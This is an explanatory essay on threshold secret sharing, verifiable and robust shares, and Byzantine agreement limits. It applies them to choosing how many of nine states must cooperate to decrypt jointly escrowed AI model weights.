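# Byzantine fault tolerance, quorum overlap and the choice of key thresholds for AI model weights held by several states

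## What a weight escrow held by several states must prevent

A group of computers or organisations is Byzantine fault tolerant if it can keep making correct joint decisions while some members fail or deliberately send false messages. Computer scientists worked out the basic limits of such fault tolerance around 1980 for computers that control aircraft, and blockchains have since given it commercial uses. The most famous limit is that a group of n members can reach agreement despite f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f+1.

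The weights of an AI model are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. States that do not want any one of them to own the weights could hold them jointly in a weight escrow. They would keep an encrypted copy and divide the key among themselves, so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to decrypt it. The same body of theory bears on the choice of that number. If it is too low, a small group of states can open the file without the others, and if it is too high, a small group can permanently stop the others from opening it.

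### How the escrow works

The party that has the finished weights, called the dealer, encrypts the whole file under a random key, commonly 256 bits long. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it needs no secrecy and every state can keep a full copy. The dealer then computes n shares from the key, gives one to each of n states (the holders), and destroys the key and every unencrypted copy of the weights. To open the escrow later, any m or more holders bring their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file. This is called an "m-of-n" rule.

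The escrow depends heavily on destroying any leftover copies of the weights and the key. A threshold cannot protect against someone using a copy of the weights they kept, and a dealer, who creates the key and splits it among the states, could keep the whole key. States that trust nobody in that role can create the key jointly.

Cutting the key into pieces is not a safe way to divide it. If a dealer cut a 256-bit key into eight 32-bit pieces, a thief with seven of them would have only about 4.3 billion possibilities left to try, which an ordinary computer could do quickly. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme without this weakness, in which any m shares recover the secret but m − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

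His idea uses the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. If the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders must be able to recover it, the dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and takes the line y = 7 + 4x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The three shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. For secrecy, the dealer does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 13, keeping only the remainder after division by 13, so the shares become 11, 2 and 6.

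Holders 1 and 2 can now recover the secret. The slope of the line through their points is 2 − 11 = −9, which is 4 modulo 13. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, which is 11 − 4 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has height 11 at x = 1. Each of the thirteen possible secrets matches exactly one slope through that point, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all thirteen remain equally likely.

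For a larger m, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree m − 1, which can be determined from m points but no fewer. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the polynomial has degree five and each of the nine holders has one point on it. Five holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, provided that the prime is larger than any possible key.

### Why states might want one

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 January 2026, sets out a concrete plan. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany,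 which are included for their place in the semiconductor supply chain. If this proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, distribute parts to each founding member, and permit decryption only when two thirds of the founding members agree.

Two thirds of nine is six, but the word "parts" leaves the mechanism open. If the file were simply cut into nine slices, all nine members would have to produce theirs before anyone could use it. A two-thirds rule therefore needs some kind of threshold scheme, and a key split 6-of-9 is the simplest that fits, though this reading is an inference. The author presents the note as work in progress and writes, "I'm sure many of the specifics are wrong", so nine and six are best treated as a worked example rather than a recommendation defended in detail.

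The author fears that the United States, the strongest member, might defect by taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Half of the project's computing capacity would be on US territory, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two thirds of the weighted votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The other voters would have at most 48% between them, so the United States could veto any such decision.

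The United States could not veto an opening of the escrow. Each of the nine states holds one share, and any six of the other eight could rebuild the key without the US share, whether or not a lawful vote had been held first. For the key to enforce the voting rule, the United States would need more shares, or its share would have to be indispensable, and either change would have other consequences.

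Events in June 2026 gave allied states a different reason for interest in weight escrow. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the country. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

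While the controls were still in force, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (a London defence think tank), complained that allied users "can lose access to a frontier model overnight". According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the episode also strengthened a concern about dependency that already dominated debates in many middle powers.

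The case offers only limited support for an escrow, because Washington restricted access to a service and nobody had deposited the weights with other governments. If an escrow had existed with at least m shares outside the United States, the allies could have opened their own copy. They would still have needed data centres able to run it and the will to defy Washington. The episode does illustrate a motive that conflicts with Forethought's. A state that fears a partner will seize the weights wants a high m, while a state that fears being cut off wants m low enough for the remaining holders to open the weights without the partner who has left.

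### Unauthorised opening and lockout

Those two fears correspond to the two ways an escrow can fail. In an unauthorised opening, somebody gathers m shares without the decision that the rules require, whether by theft, bribery or collusion among the holders. In a lockout, the states have properly decided to open the weights but cannot gather m shares. The choice of m trades one risk against the other. Under a 1-of-9 rule, one corrupt official can open the weights. A 9-of-9 rule prevents that, but a fire that destroys one share can then lock the weights permanently.

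Distributed-systems researchers describe this division with two terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. Safety means that nothing forbidden ever happens, and liveness means that what is authorised eventually happens. An unauthorised opening violates safety, and a lockout violates liveness. A less obvious safety violation occurs when two contradictory orders both appear valid, one to release the weights and one to suspend the release. This can happen without a leaked key if some states sign both orders.

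A breach of safety occurs at a definite moment and cannot be reversed, because the weights have already been copied. A lockout can usually still end, either because communications are restored or because a reluctant government changes its mind. It becomes permanent only when so many shares are lost for good that fewer than m remain. Even so, safety does not always deserve priority, because a state that needs the model during an emergency may gain nothing from an opening that succeeds a month later.

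### Dishonest, double-dealing and absent states

Much of the classical literature uses a single number, f, for the faulty members and assumes that each behaves in the worst possible way. This is rather coarse for an escrow, because raising the threshold protects against leaked shares but can make the weights unrecoverable when shares are missing. An escrow therefore needs separate counts for three kinds of faulty state.

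A dishonest state may do anything, including selling its share to an outside intelligence service and then submitting a false number at the next authorised opening. In the small example above, if holder 3 submits 7 instead of its true share, 6, holders 1 and 3 compute a slope of 11 and a secret of 0, and Shamir's basic scheme does not detect the error. They will notice that something is wrong when the file fails to decrypt, but an observer who sees only the two submitted shares cannot tell which was false.

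A double-dealing state always responds when called upon, but it may leak its share or sign contradictory orders. For example, its foreign ministry might sign "release" for one group of partners and "suspend" for another on the same day, while supplying a correct share whenever anyone asks. Telling different parties contradictory things is called equivocation.

An absent state supplies nothing, but it never colludes or signs contradictory orders. A state is absent if a newly elected government forbids its custodians to hand over the share, or if its vault burns down with the share inside. The term applies regardless of motive, because a principled refusal and an accident have the same effect on the count of shares.

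| Kind of state | Count | Can help an unauthorised opening or a contradictory order | Can contribute to a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | b | Yes | Yes |
| Double-dealing | d | Yes | No |
| Absent | a | No | Yes |

The values of b, d and a are assumptions about how many states of each kind the escrow should survive, since nobody can know the actual numbers in advance. Anyone who proposes a threshold makes these assumptions, whether or not they write them down.

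### Where the protection ends

Even a well-chosen threshold stops protecting the weights once a machine decrypts them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft on how to protect frontier models from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that "sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation". Whoever controls the machine may then be able to copy the weights and use the copy without any key shares. If the holders of the shares agree to open the weights for one week, they therefore cannot ensure that access ends after a week. They can re-encrypt the stored file under a new key and issue new shares, but this will not affect a plaintext copy.

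This weakens the nine-state plan where its author most wants it to be strong. On ordinary hardware, a model being trained or used at a US data centre has to be in readable form, and a government that seized the building would get it in that form. The escrow protects stored copies, such as a backup or a finished model awaiting a decision on deployment. For running systems, Forethought separately proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches on the data centres, though these cannot recall a copy already made.

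Researchers have looked for ways to share control without ever assembling readable weights in one place. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether several parties could train and run a model so that each must consent to every pass through it. They considered homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, and noted that several parties could share the key to a model encrypted this way. They also considered secure multiparty computation, in which each party calculates on its own fragment of the data. They ruled out both methods for training large networks, citing computational overheads of more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation.

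Their alternative was to give each party a different subset of the model's parameters. This adds little overhead, but no one can use the model if one party is absent. It also protects the model less well than a split cryptographic key. A party with most of the model can try to retrain the missing part, while a thief with five shares of a 6-of-9 key has no comparable shortcut. To measure the risk of retraining, Martic and colleagues trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, reset part of each network, and compared the computation needed to retrain it with that used in the original training. The difficulty depended mainly on the type and position of the missing part and much less on its number of parameters. They regarded their results as upper bounds on the difficulty, because a faster retraining method probably exists.

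Research continues on both splitting models among participants and running them under encryption. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant processes only a subset of the model, and pieces collected at different times do not fit together into a working whole. Encrypted inference has also grown in scale, but it usually protects the user's query rather than the weights. *Cerium* (2025), which spreads the work over several graphics processors, encrypts the query while the server holds the weights in plaintext. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted queries and encrypted weights as two common settings. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still counted shared model governance among the unsolved security problems.

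The other approach is to let the weights be readable only inside hardware that keeps them from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining them to isolated "weight enclaves" and physically limiting the rate at which data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than three years to extract. But existing chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a separate protected processor, and commercial threat models leave out physical attack, which a host government could carry out. A host could also remove the rate limiter. The other holders would therefore have to be able to check the arrangements themselves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists security that another party can verify among the conditions for keeping weights at a few known sites.

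Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and perform all computation on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure with only a narrow interface to the outside. They think it could support multilateral regimes but judge a complete module "likely several years away from production readiness". An adversary could still use the model's outputs to train an imitation. If such a module became available, states could in principle require m of n approvals for each period of use, whereas a key that opens a file gives them a say only once.

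## Setting the number of shares needed to open the weights

The number of shares needed to open the weights, m, must be high enough to prevent unauthorised openings and low enough to prevent lockouts. Colluders with m shares could rebuild the key, so the scheme is secure only if they hold at most m − 1. If more than n − m of the n shares are missing, too few remain to open the weights. Under the 6-of-9 rule that fits Forethought's proposal, five colluding states cannot open the weights, and if three states are absent, the other six still can.

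*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces the problem with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open but everyone else can, and there are 462 such groups. Nine states with a 6-of-9 rule would need 126 padlocks and 56 keys each, whereas Shamir's polynomial gives the same protection with one number per state.

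### Trading collusion against absence

The two limits, m − 1 colluders and n − m absences, always add up to n − 1. With nine holders they add up to eight, so states that want to resist five colluders and survive four absences need a tenth holder. Adding a holder also gives a thief one more government to bribe or steal from.

Often nobody knows in advance whether an unreliable state will leak its share or withhold it. If the same f states may do either, m has to satisfy both limits at once:

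f + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − f

An m within these bounds exists only if n ≥ 2f+1, and m = f+1 is then always a valid choice. For example, nine holders can tolerate f = 4 with a 5-of-9 rule. Shamir recommends this arrangement, with n = 2m − 1, for protecting cryptographic keys. He points out that it can withstand loss and theft together. If a fire destroyed four of the nine shares and thieves copied four of the remaining five, the owners could still recover the key with their five shares, but the thieves could not with four.

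The condition n ≥ 2f+1 is weaker than the n ≥ 3f+1 of Byzantine agreement, under which nine members can tolerate only two faulty ones. Opening the weights is easier because the states don't have to agree between conflicting values. The dealer chose a single key at the start, and any m genuine shares produce it, so two groups of states that open the file separately get the same weights. A decision to release or suspend has no answer fixed in advance, so two groups could reach opposite results. Preventing that requires quorums that overlap in at least one honest state.

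The options for nine holders are as follows.

| m | Colluding states resisted | Absent states survived | States able to block an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The table starts at five because any lower threshold would let a minority open the weights. Raising the threshold by one protects against one more colluding government but allows one fewer missing share. These increases are not equally valuable. A threshold of six still leaves room for three missing shares, while going from eight to nine removes the last spare share to protect against eight of the nine governments colluding.

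Election officials have run into the problem with the last row. Some online voting systems divide the key that decrypts the votes among several trustees and require all of them to take part. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, point out that this is even more fragile than a single key, since losing any one trustee's key prevents the count. In a simple remedy they describe for three trustees sitting round a table, each gives a copy of its key to the trustee on its left, so that any two can decrypt the votes.

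That remedy does not extend well to nine states. Five suitably placed states would hold all nine keys between them, so the arrangement would resist only four colluders. Any two neighbours could cause a lockout by staying away, so it would guarantee an opening only if no more than one state is absent. A 5-of-9 threshold scheme is better than these informal backups because it also resists four colluders but survives four absences.

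If the United States, whose defection Forethought's author fears, acted alone, any m of two or more would stop it. Setting m at six makes sense if Washington could also obtain shares from as many as four partners, by pressure or theft. A state that worries more about being cut off would consider whether four of the nine might one day refuse to provide their shares, in which case five is the highest safe choice.

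A failed attempt to open the weights can also weaken their protection. Suppose five states enter their shares into the machine under a 6-of-9 rule and the sixth refuses. Whoever controls the machine may now have five shares and need only one more. The states can reduce this danger by confirming that at least six will take part before anyone reveals a share, and by issuing new shares after any failed attempt.

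### When a state submits a false share

The table assumes that everyone can see which shares are missing. A dishonest state could instead submit a false number as its share. If all nine states submit shares, one of them false, and the operator picks six at random, there is a two-in-three chance that the six include the false share and the reconstructed key is wrong.

Extra shares can expose the error. In the earlier example, the threshold was two, the shares were 11, 2 and 6 (modulo 13), and holder 3 submitted 7 instead of 6. Holders 1 and 2 recover the true secret, 7, while holders 1 and 3 get 0 and holders 2 and 3 get 5. Each of the three candidate lines passes through two of the three submitted points, so the points alone don't determine which line is correct.

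With a fourth holder, whose genuine share is 10, the true line passes through the points of holders 1, 2 and 4, and no other line passes through more than two of the four points. If at most one share is false, the operator can conclude that the secret is 7 and that holder 3's share is false.

The same reasoning works for any threshold. If a holders are absent, the operator receives n − a shares, of which e are false. The true polynomial fits all but e of them. A rival polynomial that also fitted all but e would have to agree with the true one on at least n − a − 2e shares. Two polynomials of degree m − 1 that agree at m points are identical, so no rival can exist if

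n − a ≥ m + 2e.

Each false share counts twice because it takes the place of a genuine share and can also support a rival polynomial. *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares*, by Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues, gives this as the exact condition for recovering the polynomial from the shares alone, and notes that fast algorithms exist for doing so. The algorithms come from Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers use to repair damaged data. McEliece and Sarwate pointed out the close relationship between these codes and Shamir's scheme in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* (1981).

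If f states may pool their shares or submit false ones, and the designer picks the smallest safe threshold, then m = f+1 and e = f. With nobody absent, the condition becomes n ≥ (f+1) + 2f, or n ≥ 3f+1. This is the same bound as for Byzantine agreement, though no voting is involved. Requiring f+1 shares stops the colluders from opening the weights by themselves, and another 2f shares are needed to correct their false ones. The small example is the case f = 1, with four holders.

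In the nine-state example, each false share adds two to the number of shares needed, which leaves little margin. A 6-of-9 rule could handle one false share and one absence, since 6 + 2 = 8, but two false shares would require ten holders. If no shares were false, the weights could still be opened with three states absent. A dishonest state that wanted to prevent an opening would therefore do more damage by submitting a false share than by refusing to attend.

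### Recognising false shares

That requirement applies only when the operator has nothing but the shares. An escrow also has the encrypted file, and standard authenticated encryption rejects a wrong key, so the operator can try different groups of six shares until one produces a key that works. Cevallos and colleagues describe this general approach, in which a scheme that detects errors can also correct them by searching every group of the required size. They object that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of holders, but nine holders form only 84 groups of six. Even with three false shares, one of those groups contains only genuine shares. That group determines the polynomial, and any submitted share that does not lie on it is false.

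An escrow with a checkable file can tolerate as many false shares as missing ones, and the 3f+1 bound on decoding does not constrain it. But the states run the search only when they need to open the weights, so if the dealer made a mistake or cheated, they might not discover until an emergency that their shares are inconsistent.

Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, addressed this problem by letting every holder check its share on receipt. For each number that defines the polynomial, the dealer publishes a disguised version called a commitment. The commitments preserve enough arithmetic for anyone to test whether a share is right, but recovering the secret from them would take an impractical amount of computation.

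The small example can show how this works. The dealer's line is y = 7 + 4x, modulo 13. Take the powers of 16, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. They repeat after thirteen steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer publishes 16⁷, which is 49, and 16⁴, which is 28. Since holder 3's share should be 7 + 4 × 3, anyone can compute what 16 raised to that share must be:

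49 × 28³ = 13 (modulo 53)

The true share, 6, passes the test because 16⁶ is also 13. The false share, 7, fails because 16⁷ is 49. The test needs no other holder's share, so a state can check its own share on the day it receives it, and the operator can check each share that arrives at an opening. A false share then counts as a missing one, and the limits in the table apply with no allowance for error correction.

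With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all thirteen powers. Real schemes use groups so large that no known method can find it on an ordinary computer. The secrecy of Shamir's basic scheme holds however much computing power the colluders have, but with Feldman's commitments it depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve that problem without using any shares. This matters because every state already has the encrypted file, and the escrow may have to last for decades.

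Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, discuss a related objection, that the commitments always reveal a disguised copy of the secret. This is harmless when the secret is the private half of a key pair, because the disguised copy is the public half. For an escrow, the dealer could share a random number and derive the file's encryption key from it with a cryptographic hash function, so that the published value is not a disguised copy of that key.

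A second method does not depend on hard problems. In a scheme by Rabin and Ben-Or, which Cevallos and colleagues describe, the dealer attaches authentication tags to each share and gives every other holder a secret key for checking one of them. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the operator accepts a share if at least five holders' keys confirm it. Four dishonest states are too few to confirm a false share by themselves, and the chance of forging a tag that passes the check with an honest state's key can be made extremely small. The holders must all submit their shares and tags before anyone reveals a checking key, because a dishonest state could use the revealed keys to forge a tag.

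An option with less overhead is to attach one tag to the secret itself. *Nearly optimal robust secret sharing* (Cheraghchi, 2018) proves that this lets Shamir's scheme withstand any fraction of false shares below one half, compared with one third for the scheme alone. The proof assumes that the holders submit their shares simultaneously. Governments might not do so at an opening, so the rules would need to require sealed submissions. Because of the same n ≥ 2f+1 limit, no method can cope with half or more of the holders being dishonest if those holders must also be unable to recover the secret.

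Unlike tags or a search through groups, commitments also let a state prove that it still has its share without revealing it, because the published values fix what each share must be. Belenios, an online voting system that Benaloh and colleagues analyse, requires such a proof from each trustee when the key is created. Members of an escrow could repeat the proof every year and replace a lost share while enough others remained. The proof would not show that a state intended to hand over its share when asked.

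Choosing six rather than five complicates these methods, because they must then withstand five colluders, a majority of the nine states. The classical work on verifiable sharing assumes an honest majority, which lets it guarantee that the dealing succeeds. Chen and Lindell prove a version of Feldman's scheme secure for any threshold up to n, but a holder that detects an inconsistency can then only abandon the process. Pedersen's method for creating a key without a dealer, which Benaloh and colleagues also review, assumes n ≥ 2m − 1. With nine holders, that allows m = 5 but not m = 6, although later versions with additional proofs remove the restriction.

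### Choosing m above the minimum

If the states expect at most three dishonest members, m = 4 is enough to keep them from opening the weights. The states may still prefer m = 6, so that opening the weights requires broader consent. Feldman had already allowed one number for how many holders must be unable to recover a secret and a larger one for how many must be able to. *Practical Threshold Signatures* (Shoup, 2000) developed this separation for digital signatures.

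A threshold signature lets any m of n participants sign a message together without bringing the signing key to one place. Each signer contributes a signature share and a proof that the share is correct, so an incorrect share counts as a missing one. Earlier work had assumed that m was always one more than f, the number of corrupt participants. Shoup allowed any m in the range f + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − f, the same range derived above for opening a file. A valid signature proves that at least m − f honest participants approved the message.

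For nine states, the permitted choices are these:

| Dishonest states assumed (f) | Permitted m | Honest states that must take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

At the lowest threshold in each range, the dishonest states need to deceive or persuade only one honest government. Under the 6-of-9 rule with f = 3, they need three honest governments. Six is also the highest threshold at which three dishonest states cannot cause a lockout, so it is a natural choice for designers who expect up to three dishonest members and want to require as much honest consent as possible.

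Anyone buying or commissioning such a system should check what the separation guarantees. Shoup warns of a weaker notion in the literature, in which reconstruction takes the larger number of shares but the security guarantee lapses as soon as one honest participant reveals a share. A system described as needing six shares and tolerating three dishonest states might then offer no guarantee against three colluders who had tricked a fourth state into revealing its share. Shamir's scheme with m = 6 avoids this gap, because any five shares reveal nothing. Shoup's own proof assumes that the adversary chooses whom to corrupt at the outset, but an intelligence service could study the holders first and pick its targets later.

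Shoup wanted the larger threshold for Byzantine agreement over networks with unpredictable delays, which he was working on at the same time with Cachin and Kursawe. Their paper, *Random Oracles in Constantinople* (2000), presents an agreement protocol that uses threshold signatures. One threshold signature can replace many separate signatures as proof that enough participants supported a statement. For agreement, Shoup sets m = n − f and requires f to be less than n/3. With nine states, f can be at most 2, which makes m = 7. Three dishonest states would be too many for this kind of agreement, although the nine could still safely use a 6-of-9 key to open a file.

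## Why agreement among mutually distrustful parties needs n ≥ 3f+1

Agreeing on a decision is harder than opening a file because a dishonest state can tell different partners different things. Suppose nine governments send one another their votes on whether to release the weights. Four honest governments vote for release and four for suspension. The ninth tells each group that it votes the same way they do. Each group counts a five-to-four majority for its own position, so four governments treat the weights as released and four treat them as suspended.

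Engineers met this problem in computers built with spare processors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the example of processors that synchronize their clocks by exchanging readings and averaging them. If a faulty clock reports different times to different processors, they compute different averages. According to Lamport's note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault. The paper proved that it takes four, and that n processors can tolerate f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f+1.

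Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport later said he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem this name.

### What the states must achieve

Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, states the problem as three requirements. Agreement means that all honest parties reach the same decision. Validity means that if all honest parties start with the same preference, that preference becomes the decision. Termination means that every honest party eventually decides. The requirements apply only to honest parties, since no protocol can control what dishonest parties do.

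Any two of these requirements are easy to satisfy without the third. If every state always chooses suspension, the states agree and reach a decision, but they suspend even when all of them want release. If every state follows its own preference, a unanimous preference is carried out, but states with different preferences act differently. If no state ever decides, no decisions conflict, but the weights stay locked.

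The 1982 paper shows how four generals can cope with one traitor. A commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, he may send each lieutenant a different order, but the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they received, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice. If there is no majority, they follow a default, which in the paper is to retreat.

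This procedure relies on messages always arriving and on everyone noticing when one is missing. Governments can't count on either during a crisis, when a link may fail or a ministry may take weeks to reply.

### Deriving the limit by counting votes

A simpler approach is to collect signatures, with an order taking effect once q of the n states have signed it. Any set of q states is a quorum. An honest state signs at most one of two contradictory orders. The number q must satisfy two conditions.

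The f dishonest states may refuse to sign anything, so the other states must be able to form a quorum without them:

q ≤ n − f

The other condition prevents contradictory orders. Two quorums contain 2q signatures between them, but there are only n states, so at least 2q − n states must have signed both. If all the states in this overlap could be dishonest, one quorum could approve "release" and another "suspend". The overlap must therefore contain at least one honest state, which means it must be larger than f:

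2q − n ≥ f + 1

The overlap is largest when q is as large as the first condition permits, which is n − f. Substituting that value gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n − 2f ≥ f + 1, and therefore

n ≥ 3f + 1.

If one of four states is dishonest, a quorum needs three signatures. Any two quorums then share at least two states, so they share at least one honest state. With only three states, a quorum can require at most two signatures, because the third state might stay silent. Two quorums may then have only the dishonest state in common.

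With ten states, three of them dishonest, a quorum needs seven signatures. Any two such quorums share at least four states, so at least one shared state is honest. If six signatures were enough, two quorums might share only two states, both dishonest. If eight were required, three silent states could block every decision.

Roughgarden reaches the same limit by considering one honest party waiting for replies. It can count on only n − f replies, including its own, because the f dishonest parties may never answer. But the f missing replies may be from honest parties whose messages are late, in which case f of the replies it has received are from dishonest parties. For honest replies to outnumber false ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Each dishonest party in effect cancels two honest ones, because one honest party's delay can't be told apart from a fault and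 a false message contradicts another's reply.

In their 1980 proof, Pease and colleagues used the fact that two groups with more than (n + f)/2 members each must share more than f members. The smallest safe quorum is therefore the first whole number above (n + f)/2. When n is exactly 3f+1, that number is 2f+1, which is also the largest quorum that can form without the dishonest states, so the designer has no choice of quorum size. Adding states can allow a choice. For example, nine states that expect two dishonest members can require either six or seven signatures.

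One honest state in the overlap prevents two contradictory orders, but it may not be enough for someone who later asks the states which order they approved. *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1997) studies this problem for data stored on several servers. Faulty servers can withhold data signed by the party that wrote them, but cannot alter them unnoticed. When the data are unsigned, the correct answers from the overlap must outnumber the false ones. The overlap must then contain at least 2f+1 servers, and the paper's scheme requires n > 4f. Tolerating three faulty servers therefore takes thirteen servers, compared with ten for the signed orders above.

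So the limit depends partly on how a protocol uses its quorums. The count does not rule out a cleverer protocol, perhaps one without quorums, that could tolerate more dishonest states.

### Why no other protocol can do better

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), ruled this out for every protocol that must work when nobody knows how long messages may take. They introduced the assumption of partial synchrony. In one version, messages may be late or lost for a time, but from some moment onward every message arrives within a fixed delay. The participants do not know in advance when that moment will come and receive no signal when it does.

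This reasonably describes governments whose communications may fail in a crisis but will eventually recover. It lies between two extremes. If messages can always take arbitrarily long, an earlier theorem shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one participant might crash. If every message always arrives within a known time, much stronger protocols exist, but a single unexpectedly long outage could break them.

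The proof assumes a protocol that beats the limit and shows that it must fail. Suppose nine states, split into groups A, B and C of three each, use a protocol claimed to tolerate three dishonest members. They must decide whether to release the weights or suspend access. Messages between A and B, and between B and C, arrive promptly, but no messages get through between A and C. This could happen in three situations, or "worlds".

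| World | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest, wants release | Honest, wants release | Dishonest, silent | A and B release |
| 2 | Dishonest, silent | Honest, wants suspension | Honest, wants suspension | B and C suspend |
| 3 | Honest, wants release | Dishonest, tells A and C different things | Honest, wants suspension | A releases, C suspends |

In World 1, the three states in C never reply. The protocol is supposed to tolerate three dishonest states, so termination requires A and B to decide without C eventually, say by day 10. All the honest states want release, so validity requires them to choose it.

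In World 2, the states in A never reply, and the states in B and C all want suspension. By the same reasoning, B and C must decide to suspend, say by day 12.

In World 3, A and C are both honest, but messages between them take more than twelve days. The dishonest states in B run the protocol twice. With A, they behave as they would in World 1, claiming to want release and to have heard nothing from C. With C, they behave as they would in World 2. A receives the same messages as in World 1, so it decides on release by day 10. C receives the same messages as in World 2, so it decides on suspension by day 12. Two groups of honest states have made contradictory decisions, so the protocol doesn't guarantee agreement.

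The argument doesn't depend on how the protocol works internally. Whether it uses quorums, leaders or hundreds of rounds of messages, B only has to run two copies of it. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) calls this a "split-brain" attack. Decentralized Thoughts, a research blog on distributed computing, points out that the proof works even if the attacker has to choose the members of B before the protocol starts.

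The division into groups needs n ≤ 3f so that no group has more members than the protocol must tolerate. With ten states, one group would have at least four members. If that group stopped responding, a protocol designed for three dishonest states would be allowed to wait, and the argument for World 1 or World 2 would fail.

The argument relies on termination and validity for the decisions in Worlds 1 and 2, and on unknown delays for the mistake in World 3. If A knew that every honest message arrives within five days, it would wait that long and receive C's messages before deciding. World 3 also requires B to send A and C contradictory messages. If faulty states could only fall silent, n ≥ 2f+1 would be enough, and nine states could tolerate four faulty ones. Deadlines that hold, or a shared record that exposes contradictory statements, can therefore loosen the bound.

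A negotiator could remove the contradiction in World 3 by weakening validity. The states could agree, for example, that access stays suspended whenever some of them do not reply, so A and B would suspend in World 1. But Dwork and colleagues proved their theorem with a much weaker validity requirement, which is only that if every state is honest and all want the same thing, that must be the decision.

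The proposed rule fails even this test when all nine states are honest and want release, but C's messages are late. A and B cannot distinguish this from World 1, so they suspend access. States may still prefer such a rule, because an unwanted suspension is easier to reverse than an unwanted release. But under this rule, any three silent states, or a long enough communications failure, can prevent a release.

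The one-third limit also applies to randomised agreement protocols, a result that *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) attributes to Karlin and Yao. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) reduces the number of messages when few participants are actually faulty, but it still requires fewer than a third to be faulty under partial synchrony. Its protocol for networks with known delays tolerates any proportion of faulty participants below one half.

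### Why signatures do not remove the bound

Digital signatures prevent a state from denying what it said, but they do not remove the need for n ≥ 3f+1 when messages may not arrive on time. They do defeat a different argument for the same bound, which Lamport and colleagues gave in 1982. That argument assumes that every message arrives on time, and it depends on a traitor being able to misreport what somebody else said.

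A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first cannot tell whether the commander sent contradictory orders or the second lieutenant is lying. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant must obey and attack. If the commander is the traitor and told the second lieutenant to retreat, the second must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

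Lamport and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. They also warn against trusting informal arguments such as the one about three generals, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous version.

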